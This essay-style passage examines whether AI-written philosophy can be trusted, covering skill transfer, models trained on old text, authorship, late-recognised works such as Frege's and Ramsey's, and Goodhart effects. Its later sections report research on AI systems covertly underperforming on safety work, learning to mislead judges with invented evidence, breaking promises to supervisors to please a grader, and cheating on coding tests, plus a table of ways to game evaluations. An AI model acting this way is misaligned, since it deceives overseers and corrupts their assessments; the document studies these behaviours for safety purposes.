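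Another participant suggested that intelligence and careful thinking explain success in both fields, and pointed out that Dai himself is good at cryptography and philosophy. Dai answered that cryptographers have to be intelligent and careful to survive, but most don't seem to be particularly good philosophers. He suspects that philosophy also requires good philosophical intuitions. This evidence is rather weak, because Dai has to rely on his own philosophical judgement to decide which cryptographers are good philosophers. Even without it, though, Shulman's plan would still need positive evidence that the skills transfer.

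A more specific problem is that a record tests only the rules of reasoning that affected the answers. Two systems might handle proofs, experiments and forecasts in the same way, but disagree about moral intuitions. One might treat the judgement that a surgeon may not kill a patient for his organs as strong evidence against utilitarianism, while the other dismisses it as a bias. They could have identical records, because no theorem or forecast depends on this difference. Other rules affect the record but may suit only some subjects. For example, a strong preference for simple theories has served physicists well, but if there are several independent moral duties, the same preference would push a system towards a single moral principle that is false.

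Bentham's Bulldog accepts that in ethics the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but argues that training a system to be accurate elsewhere may improve its intuitions too. For example, people often neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture it, and a superintelligence presumably would not. This seems right for biases that nearly everyone regards as errors, such as being willing to pay no more to save 200,000 birds than 2,000. The argument doesn't help with the footbridge case, where philosophers disagree about whether the reluctance to push is an error.

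A system that has never felt pain might also be unable to recognize that pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that it could learn this from human writing. But it would learn people's mistaken intuitions the same way, and a good record in mathematics would not show which intuitions were mistaken. Bentham's Bulldog is far from certain that any plan will work, and gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

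### How well skills transfer now

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Shulman's premise could still hold, because the system that is best at mathematics could also be the best at philosophy, even if all the systems are much worse at philosophy. But if the gap is wide, we can't safely infer from a system's nearly perfect record in mathematics that its philosophical answers are nearly always right. "Thinking" modes also make little difference to how well models rate philosophical arguments, which is another reason for caution.

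Skills may fail to transfer even within physics. *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (Zhang 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues. They gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It learned something about them, but it came up with a different wrong law for each system instead of finding Newton's single law of gravity. Mullainathan thinks we should judge AI systems by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as by their predictions. Shulman could add these criteria to his comparison, but he would then have to decide in advance how much simplicity matters, which is one of the questions the comparison is meant to answer.

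Mullainathan is more positive about an AI system that in May 2026 disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He calls this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions and did not just search by brute force. So some conceptual skill seems to come with mathematical skill, at least where a proof can show whether the new concepts work.

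A record of what a system can do also doesn't guarantee that the system will do it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a capable model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. If a system did this with philosophy, readers would have no answer key to help them notice.

### Models trained on old text

Researchers could make their tests more like philosophy by using conceptual advances people have already made. In a historical hold-out test, they train a model only on text from before an advance, then see whether it finds the advance or at least recognises it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

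Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) instead rewrites famous discoveries as puzzles without their technical vocabulary, but a model might still recognise them. A puzzle about Smith, Jones and ten coins would remind most epistemologists of Gettier even if it never used the word "knowledge".

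Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old books and newspapers. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares some of these models with a small modern one. The last column shows scores on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% |
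| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the best-known attempt at rediscovery. According to Zhang, Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and described to it observations that had puzzled physicists, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein reach general relativity. One of the model's answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and often only imitated the language of old physics books. Hla has since trained *GPT-1905* on text that ends just before Einstein's papers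 on special relativity and light quanta.

One good phrase among many bad answers could be luck, and the lift was a large hint. The failures don't show much either, because a model that scores 37% on school science was unlikely to discover relativity, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, suggest testing their 1930 model on later work such as Turing's 1936 paper. That test would be useful to philosophers because Turing's analysis of calculation is one of the clearest conceptual advances. So far they have tried an easier test, in which they show models trained on old text a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and ask for new ones. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one, the model changed a plus sign to a minus, turning a program that encoded a message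 into one that decoded it. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size.

Later knowledge also gets into these models by accident, because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and had information about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues mention a model of nineteenth-century London that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Teaching a model to hold a conversation can add more later knowledge, because developers often use a modern model for this training. After such training, an early version of talkie wrote in the style of online lists. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues built their model's example answers from the words of passages written before 1913, plus a few function words such as "the".

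One way to look for leaks is to measure how poorly a model predicts text about later events. This measure, called surprise, is given in bits per byte. It is one bit if the model gives the right next byte a probability of one half, and two bits if it gives it a quarter. Surprise should rise after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 and found that surprise rose gradually, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up much of the later training text end in 1820. The measure can confirm that a model contains little information about later decades in general, but it would not detect a single footnote explaining Turing's idea.

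Recognising an advance is easier than finding one, and easier to score. Researchers could give talkie Turing's argument and a plausible but failed account of calculation, both written in the vocabulary of 1930, and ask it which is better. The failed accounts are essential because a model that praised every new idea would also praise Turing's. A model that guessed on twenty such pairs would get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time.

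It would be hard to find twenty suitable advances in philosophy. Philosophers would have to agree that each one was an advance, and nothing too similar could appear in earlier texts. Gettier's cases fail the second condition for a model with a 1930 cutoff, because Russell described a similar case in 1912 and denied that it was knowledge. In his example, a man correctly believes that the late prime minister's last name began with B, but only because he thinks the late prime minister was Balfour, when it was Campbell-Bannerman.

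Even a clear pass on this test would not show that the system that wrote the reader's essay can be trusted. Its training data includes Turing, Gettier and the replies to them, so it can't be tested this way. Researchers would have to train another model in the same way on old text, and there isn't enough old text to train one as capable as a leading model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, or word fragments, which they think is enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

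### Authorship as evidence

Readers of human philosophy already rely on records when they decide what to read. Eric Schwitzgebel defends this in a July 2026 argument quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He argues that when an expert writes a text, readers have better evidence that its view is worth thinking about than when a language model writes the same words. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers have limited time and can't check every detail outside their speciality. He also thinks approving a model's text is a poor substitute for writing one's own, because an expert's choice of words reflects things she may not realize she is responding to. He concludes that journals should reject papers written by AI.

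In the comments, Dale Miller objected that this last step doesn't follow, because publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. Another commenter replied that published papers vary a lot, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more than any referee. A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose referees accept 80% of good papers and 30% of bad ones. If half of an author's papers are good, an accepted one has a 73% chance of being good. If only a tenth of a system's papers are good, the chance is 23%, so authorship matters unless referees almost never accept bad papers.

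Matthew Braham asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would be worth reading. Once a computer has checked every step of a proof, readers can trust it without knowing who wrote it. Braham's other example, an AI solution to the problem of consciousness, can't be checked this way, so evidence about its source would be more useful to a reader.

That evidence is becoming harder to get. Eli Alshanetsky pointed out that journals have no public way to verify that a person wrote a paper, so a ban would rely on authors' honesty and editors' suspicions. Another commenter said he used to assume that a philosopher's difficult passage made sense and would be worth the effort, but he has no such confidence in a difficult passage by Claude.

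An AI system could earn some of this trust with a public record of its own. The record would have to cover one version used in one way, because a new version or different instructions can change how a system reasons. It would also have to include everything the system wrote under those conditions, because a developer who generates ten thousand essays and publishes only the best fifty can make a poor system look like a good philosopher. The record should be broken down by subject, as human reputations are, since people don't trust a logician about ethics merely because her proofs are correct.

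Part of a system's record could be checked against known answers. For example, researchers could plant mistakes in arguments and count how often the system catches them. For its original philosophy, the record would consist of other people's opinions of its earlier essays. Like a human expert's reputation, that part of the record would be only as reliable as the judgement of the people who formed those opinions.

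## Philosophical advances recognised late

Good philosophical work can go unrecognised for decades. Many philosophers now regard Gottlob Frege's 1879 book as the beginning of modern logic, but very few logicians built on it for more than twenty years. If this happens often, a poor reception is weak evidence against a new essay. Researchers have measured late recognition in science by counting citations, and there is one small study of philosophy.

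### Sleeping beauties

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that almost nobody cites for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, described each one by how long it slept, how deeply it slept (at most one citation a year counts as deep), and how many citations a year it received in the four years after it woke. According to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, about one paper in 10,000 met his criteria. Glänzel, in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, searched 450,000 articles indexed in 1980 for ones that received very few citations in five years and a great many in the next fifteen, and also concluded that such cases are rare.

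These counts depend on where one draws the lines. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided this with a score they call the beauty coefficient. On a graph of a paper's yearly citations, draw a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. For each year up to the peak, take the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, and divide it by the actual number, or by 1 if there were none. The coefficient is the sum of the results:

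B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ),

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. Suppose nobody cites a paper until ten years after publication, when 20 people do. The line rises by two a year, so B is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper whose citations climbed steadily to the same peak would score 0.

Ke and colleagues calculated B, a measure of delayed recognition, for 22,379,244 papers in the natural and social sciences. They found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so late recognition is rare only in its extreme forms. Of the 1,000 papers with the highest B scores, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

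A late surge in citations does not always mean late recognition. Einstein's 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete, has the fourteenth-highest score, with an awakening in 1994, but leading physicists were arguing about it within months of publication.

*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years will become a "sleeping beauty", one that becomes famous later, at about one in a thousand. A good paper may never become famous, so this figure doesn't measure the chance that an unnoticed paper is good.

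Philosophy too seems to produce few sleeping beauties, papers that go almost unnoticed for years and then attract many citations. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2015) followed about 2,760 articles that four leading philosophy journals published between 1990 and 2014. A fifth had no citations, and just over half had five or fewer. Nearly all the articles that passed thirty citations had started collecting them early, and Healy found only four plausible exceptions. The most extreme was Mark Bedau's "Weak Emergence" (1997), which went about ten years without a citation and then gained almost fifty in the next six or seven.

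Healy studied only articles published in prestigious journals, so his study can't show what happens to work that those journals reject. Neglect may be more common elsewhere. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Philosophy Has High Rate of Uncited Publications* counted by hand and found citations to 28 of 30 articles in *Noûs*, one of Healy's four journals, but to only 35 of 51 in *Erkenntnis*. Twenty-five years is also too short to catch a case like Frege's.

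### Frege's notation

Authors sometimes exaggerate how much their work was neglected. David Hume complained that his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) "fell dead-born from the press", but several journals reviewed it within about two years. Frege's work was also less neglected than people usually say.

Frege's *Begriffsschrift*, or "concept-script", gave logicians a way to handle sentences that combine "every" and "some". "For every number there is a larger one" is true, while "there is a number larger than every number" is false, although they differ only in whether "every" or "some" (here "there is") comes first. The traditional logic derived from Aristotle had no general method for such sentences, which mathematicians use constantly.

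Thiel (2021), in *Gottlob Freges späte Wirkung*, shows that Frege's contemporaries did not ignore his *Begriffsschrift*. It received six reviews within three years, while a comparable book by Ernst Schröder, the leading German logician, had received three. Schröder's own review of Frege ran to more than thirteen pages. But the reviewers mostly failed to see the importance of what was new in the book.

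Frege's work was recognised late partly because of his notation. He stacked statements down the right-hand side of the page and connected them with lines on the left. This made brackets unnecessary, but printers had to set the formulas by hand, and no other logician adopted the system. Even Bertrand Russell, who later championed Frege's work, remembered being put off by its "crabbed symbolism".

The notation can't be the whole explanation, because Frege also wrote without it. The philosopher Carl Stumpf advised him to explain his ideas in ordinary language first, and he did so in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). The book received five reviews, but Hermann von Helmholtz and Leopold Kronecker didn't mention it in the essays on number they published in 1887. The ideas were also hard. Giuseppe Peano, who designed a much more popular notation, still called this part of logic abstruse in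 1894.

Frege began to gain recognition when his larger project failed. Russell discovered a contradiction in the system from which Frege hoped to derive arithmetic, and in 1903 he discussed Frege's work with obvious respect in a 22-page appendix. In 1910 Russell and Alfred North Whitehead named Frege as their main influence in logical analysis. Most English-speaking philosophers began reading him only after translations appeared in 1950 and 1952.

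In the 1880s, Charles Sanders Peirce developed a treatment of "every" and "some" similar to Frege's, so logicians did not have to wait for Frege to be rediscovered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic* (2023), there is still some controversy over exactly what was new in Frege. The neglect of his book therefore held logicians back less than is often claimed.

### Ramsey's theory of belief

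Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, when he was 23, and read it to a philosophy club in Cambridge. He argued that a probability can be a person's degree of belief, and that we can measure it by what she is willing to do.

In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks she knows the way but could cross a field to ask someone. Let r be the value to her of taking the right road, w the value of taking the wrong one, and p her confidence in her choice. If she doesn't ask, she can expect pr + (1 − p)w. If she asks, she gets r minus the inconvenience f. The two are equal when

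p = 1 − f / (r − w).

By Ramsey's measure, if the right road is worth 10 units more to a traveller than the wrong one, and she would put up with at most 2 units of inconvenience to ask the way, she is 80% confident that she is on the right road. Ramsey also argued that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could be led to accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

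Ramsey died in January 1930 without having published the essay. His friend Richard Braithwaite included it in a 1931 collection, *The Foundations of Mathematics and other Logical Essays*. John Maynard Keynes, whose own theory of probability Ramsey had attacked, reviewed the book and conceded some of his points. But few of the people who could have used Ramsey's theory noticed it. According to Zappia, the statistician Leonard Savage still described Bruno de Finetti in 1950 as the main innovator, who had stood alone against the view that all probabilities come from observed frequencies. De Finetti had developed a similar theory and lectured on it in Paris in 1935 (Galavotti 1991, *The notion of subjective probability*). Savage cited Ramsey in his own book in 1954, and detailed discussions of Ramsey's theory followed from 1956.

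Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" was probably recognised late because it appeared among papers on logic, where economists and statisticians had little reason to look. Economists also had less use for a theory of this kind until 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put expected utility at the centre of their book on games. Ramsey's standing doesn't explain the delay, since Keynes admired him and he had already published influential papers in economics.

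### Hermann's objection to von Neumann

The most disputed of these neglected works was also a criticism of von Neumann. In 1932 he had argued that nobody could add hidden variables (further facts that determine the result of each measurement) to quantum mechanics without abandoning essential parts of the theory. One of his premises was that the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages. In 1935 the mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann accepted that this holds for particles that share a quantum state, but objected that von Neumann had given no reason to think it holds for smaller groups that also share the same values of the hidden variables.

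Electron spin shows why this matters. In suitable units, a measurement along either of two perpendicular directions gives +1 or −1. The quantity that quantum mechanics treats as their sum needs a separate measurement, which always gives +√2 or −√2. An individual electron's values cannot add up this way, because two numbers that are each 1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. The averages can still add up. If we prepare electrons with spin +1 in the first direction, their average in the second is 0. The "sum" comes out as +√2 about 85% of the time and −√2 otherwise, so its average is 1.

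Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, shows that Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read a 1933 draft by Hermann and took it very seriously, although the usual story is that physicists ignored her until John Bell made the same objection in 1966. Von Weizsäcker conceded that mathematics alone could not rule out hidden variables. But he thought there were strong physical reasons against them, and Heisenberg later persuaded Hermann of this too. She published her objection in an obscure philosophical series, and her four-page summary for physicists did not mention von Neumann. A physicist who read only the summary would have concluded that there was no point in looking for hidden variables.

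Politics may also have contributed to the delay. *Grete Hermann's ethical philosophy of physics* (Reichenberger, 2024) describes how Hermann worked against the Nazis and went into exile in Britain by early 1938. Most of her writing was about ethics and politics. Reichenberger adds that her work on physics was never entirely forgotten.

Experts still disagree about whether Hermann was right. Dieks argues that von Neumann defined the sum of two quantities so that their averages add up, in which case the premise can't be false. Mermin and Schack reply in *Homer nodded* (2018) that von Neumann's other premises already define the sum, so the premise about averages is a real assumption that he should have questioned. Their reply seems right about the logic, although Dieks may be right that von Neumann claimed less than his critics suppose. If Dieks is also right about the definition, the obscurity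 of Hermann's objection was partly deserved.

### The works nobody found

People went back to all three works after someone better placed took up the same problem. Russell was trying to derive mathematics from logic when he studied Frege, Savage was building a theory of subjective probability, and Bell's paper gave historians a reason to look for earlier critics of von Neumann. If nobody had returned to these problems, the works might still be unknown.

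The known cases are a biased sample because they include only works that were eventually recognised. Suppose historians can list 20 important philosophical works that were neglected at first. If these are half of all such works, another 20 remain unrecognised. If they are one in a hundred, another 1,980 do. The list would be the same in either case, so we can use it to show that competent judges miss good work, but not to estimate how often.

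Citation data have the same gap. Ke and colleagues used a database of 35.2 million papers but analysed only those cited at least once, which excluded almost 12.8 million. Some of these were too recent to have been cited, and most of the rest were presumably unimportant, but nobody has read them all to check.

### What a poor reception shows

These cases matter for AI-written philosophy because readers will have to judge most of it quickly. Suppose 5% of essays are good, and readers wrongly approve 10% of the bad ones. If readers approve 80% of the good essays that use familiar terms, a rejected essay in familiar terms has about a 1% chance of being good. If they approve only 30% of the good essays that use unfamiliar terms, a rejected essay in unfamiliar terms has about a 4% chance, close to the original 5%. Rejection is therefore weak evidence against an essay in unfamiliar terms, but about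 96% of those rejections are still correct because most of the essays are bad.

Early reception may be especially misleading for the most original work. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes a 2017 study suggesting that transformative scientific papers usually take longer to have an effect than incremental ones.

Some causes of delay are easy to remove. An AI system can restate its argument in standard terms, or for economists as well as philosophers, with almost no extra work. This might have helped Ramsey's essay reach statisticians. It would probably have helped Frege less, since his plain-language book also persuaded few people, and a translation into familiar terms can leave out what is new.

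Another safeguard is to keep rejected essays and the reasons for rejecting them, then have new readers judge a random sample some years later without seeing the first verdict. If they reread 200 of 10,000 rejected essays and find four good ones, the best estimate is that about 200 of the 10,000 are good, though the true number could easily be from 50 to 500. The sample must be random, because rereading only the essays that somebody remembers would repeat the bias in the historical cases. Some of the new readers should come from other fields, because many of science's sleeping beauties found their readers there.

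Whenever philosophers accept a new idea, someone can also search the archive of rejected essays for earlier versions of it, as historians did with Hermann after Bell. The first readers were probably wrong to reject each match, and their recorded reasons may show whether they objected to the argument or just didn't understand it. Such a search can't find good ideas that philosophers still reject. Rereading the essays might, but the new readers have no known answers to check their judgments against either, and if they learned philosophy from the same teachers and books as the first readers, they may reject the same good essays.

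## What happens when a test becomes a target

AI developers could also use an archive of essays with readers' verdicts to train a system to write essays that readers approve of. Approval would then be weaker evidence that an essay is good. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives Marilyn Strathern's simpler version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes the target. The paper's example is a bounty on rat tails in colonial Hanoi, where rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so the animals would breed and produce more tails.

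### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimising the proxy. It distinguishes four kinds, all of which could affect philosophy.

A regressional effect requires only an imperfect proxy. If a journal publishes the 1% of submissions that referees rate highest, it selects for generous referees as well as good papers, so the published papers will be overrated on average.

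An extremal effect occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. In a human philosopher's paper, a long list of references is some sign that the author has read widely. But a language model can easily cite 4,000 works, and that doesn't show that its paper is a hundred times better informed than one that cites 40.

Causal effects occur when someone changes the proxy without changing what it used to depend on. Good philosophers often qualify their claims because they have noticed difficulties. If a teacher makes all her students add a paragraph of qualifications, their essays will look more careful, but the students won't have noticed any more difficulties.

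An adversarial effect occurs when people exploit the proxy for their own ends, as the rat catchers did. For example, an author who knows that referees like replies to objections can invent a few weak objections and refute them.

These kinds of Goodhart effect often occur together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, disputes the list, arguing that the adversarial category is too broad and that Goodhart's law was not originally about regressional effects. The second objection is reasonable, since a regressional effect can leave a proxy quite useful, though it can also do a lot of damage.

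### The best of a thousand essays

Suppose an essay's score is its quality plus its persuasiveness, where "persuasiveness" means whatever raises the score without making the essay better. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 values from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best essay scores about 4.6. The expected quality of an essay with score s is

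s × V_Q / (V_Q + V_P),

where V_Q is the variance of quality and V_P the variance of persuasiveness. Here the fraction is one half, so about 2.3 of the winner's 4.6 points are quality. This is much better than choosing an essay at random, which gives an average quality of 0, but worse than the 3.2 that a perfect judge would get.

If persuasiveness instead has four times the variance of quality, the best score rises to about 7.2, but only a fifth of it, about 1.4, comes from quality. A journal's best scores could therefore rise from 4.6 to 7.2 over the years while the quality of the papers receiving them fell from 2.3 to 1.4, if AI systems came to vary more in persuasiveness.

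*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayes's theorem against regressional effects, which here means multiplying each score by the fraction in the formula. A reader who did this would have more realistic expectations but would still pick the same essay, because every score shrinks in the same proportion. She would also need an estimate of the fraction, which requires measuring quality separately from persuasiveness, and people use scores because they can't do that.

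The bell curve is also an optimistic assumption, because it makes extreme values very rare. Suppose instead that one essay in a thousand contains an error so persuasive that it adds 10 to the score and nothing to the quality. Such an essay outscores almost any essay without such an error. Most batches of 100 contain no such essay, and the average quality of the winner is about 1.6. But a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, so the average quality of the winner falls to about 1.0.

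El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimising a measure backfires depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Nobody has measured how common extremely persuasive errors are in philosophy. But if Anselm's ontological argument is unsound, it is an error that some very able philosophers have defended over nine centuries.

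### Training for approval

A journal only selects from the essays it receives, while a developer can change the system that writes them. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. The grader may be a person, a set of automatic checks, or a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict people's ratings.

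In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. To have a known standard, they used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. When the researchers selected the best of many answers, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed the curve

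R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection had shifted the answers from what the language model would normally produce, and α and β are constants. The gain is largest when d is α/2β, and it has disappeared when d is twice that.

A 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with human judges. People had a few minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about a long text or programs the model had written. After training for approval, the model was no better at either task, but people accepted its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often and its faulty programs about 18 points more often. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that were harder to read.

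These experiments used much weaker models than today's and measured how the training changed the answers. It is harder to find out whether a model has learned to pursue the grader's approval itself, because whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

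Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

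| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version therefore followed the grader's preference much more closely than the earlier one. The reversal matters because a model that reads only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing, and change its behaviour to please them. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader against users or the leadership generally grew during training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership.

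All of these results are about coding, where developers use reinforcement learning heavily and models can often tell what the grader checks. Models might not show the same tendency when they write essays on free will, but researchers could adapt the method to find out, without needing an answer key. They could train one copy of a model on documents describing graders who admire compatibilism and users who despise it, and another copy on documents describing the reverse. If the copies then defended opposite conclusions, their essays would be poor evidence about free will, though agreement between them would not show that their conclusion was right.

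### The AI Security Institute's argument

In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues, at Britain's AI Security Institute, examined how such training could affect a whole body of research. They consider a plan in which AI systems do more and more alignment research, and each generation helps to show that the next is safe. This research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that the assessment could be disastrously wrong even if the systems doing the research aren't sabotaging it.

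The argument depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which people judge badly. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't say exactly what makes something look like a bus, but they can easily tell whether there is one in a photograph. Bad judgement can last a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's special relativity. They had time to correct the mistake. Alignment researchers may not have time to correct theirs if people deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Philosophers usually have plenty of time but few experiments that could correct them.

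Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research will be harder to spot than errors in human research:

1. Training for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.
2. AI systems make mistakes that people don't expect. A system might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested what the test is for.
3. Systems with the same training tend to make correlated errors.
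4. AI systems can produce far more research than people can, which makes it harder to notice when many results depend on each other.
5. Some arguments may use concepts or rules of thumb that people cannot follow at all.

The first reason is the most important for philosophy. Suppose a set of essays contains 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 50 obvious ones and 10% of the 50 subtle ones, so they find 50. Training then removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, leaving 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers now find only about 9 of these 50. The training has helped, because they miss about 41 errors instead of 50. But if they still assume that they catch half of all errors, they will think they missed only about 9.

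Even when each piece of research is correct, people can reach a wrong conclusion by combining the results incorrectly. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. A safe system would pass all ten of its tests, while an unsafe one would have a one in three chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a false assumption that would let any system pass, the chance that it is unsafe is about 9%.

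An AI system could pick out the few papers that matter most, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust its choice. They also doubt that debate solves the problem. Debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and correlated findings, and existing protocols have no satisfactory way to do this. Some of the smaller questions would also require judgements on which experts disagree. Breaking up a question is still useful if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do.

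### Grounds for optimism

Human researchers want approval too, and philosophers have always had to please referees. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors, and claim only that AI research will be worse in this respect. The difference may be mainly one of degree, since a philosopher gets perhaps a few hundred referees' reports in her career and ignores some of them, while a developer can train a model on many thousands of ratings.

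Carlsmith was more hopeful a year earlier, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, mainly because AI systems can first do a huge amount of research that experiments can check, including research on how to evaluate everything else. For example, they could test oversight methods, or study how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks people can't. He thinks such experiments could be extremely powerful if the systems aren't scheming, even if nobody understands much about what happens inside the models.

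This could also help philosophers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. Researchers could give non-experts different kinds of help with philosophical arguments and see which brings their verdicts closest to the experts'. Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues also suggest planting mistakes for people to find, but they would have an AI system hide them across a whole collection of papers. Both experiments would expose weak methods of review, although a method that brings beginners up to the level of experts might not help experts improve.

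Carlsmith's other reason is that many fields have trouble evaluating AI work, so companies will spend a lot of money on the problem. He adds that errors in those fields may matter less, and that the solutions may arrive too late for alignment. This reason is weaker for philosophy, because few companies lose money when their models get philosophy wrong.

### How a developer could game each test

Training or selection can produce most of the methods in this table without anyone intending it.

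| Test | How to game it | How costly that is |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Train AI systems on the same texts or on each other's answers | Very cheap, and it often happens by accident |
| Consistency | Reward stable verdicts, drop inconvenient judgements, or claim very little | Cheap |
| Debate | Use length, jargon and arguments whose faulty step is hard to find | Cheap against a weak opponent, harder against an equal one |
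| Fruitfulness | Generate follow-up papers and choose problems the theory already solves | Cheap for papers, expensive for independent users |
| Formal checks | Choose premises or definitions that guarantee the conclusion | Cheap for the premises, nearly impossible for the proof itself |
| Empirical checks | Cheat on the test, or report only the experiments that worked | Expensive if outsiders design and repeat the experiments |
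| Track record | Publish only the best results, or perform well only on work that people check | Cheap if the developer keeps the record, expensive if outsiders do |

Consistency is easy to produce because it depends only on how a system's answers relate to each other. The small model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* became more consistent without becoming a better moral judge. Empirical checks can also be easy to game if the system has access to the test. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases when a coding task was impossible.

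A track record is weak evidence about a system that has learned to pursue approval. Højmark and colleagues expect such systems to generalise badly where the grader is absent or flawed, as it may be in philosophy.

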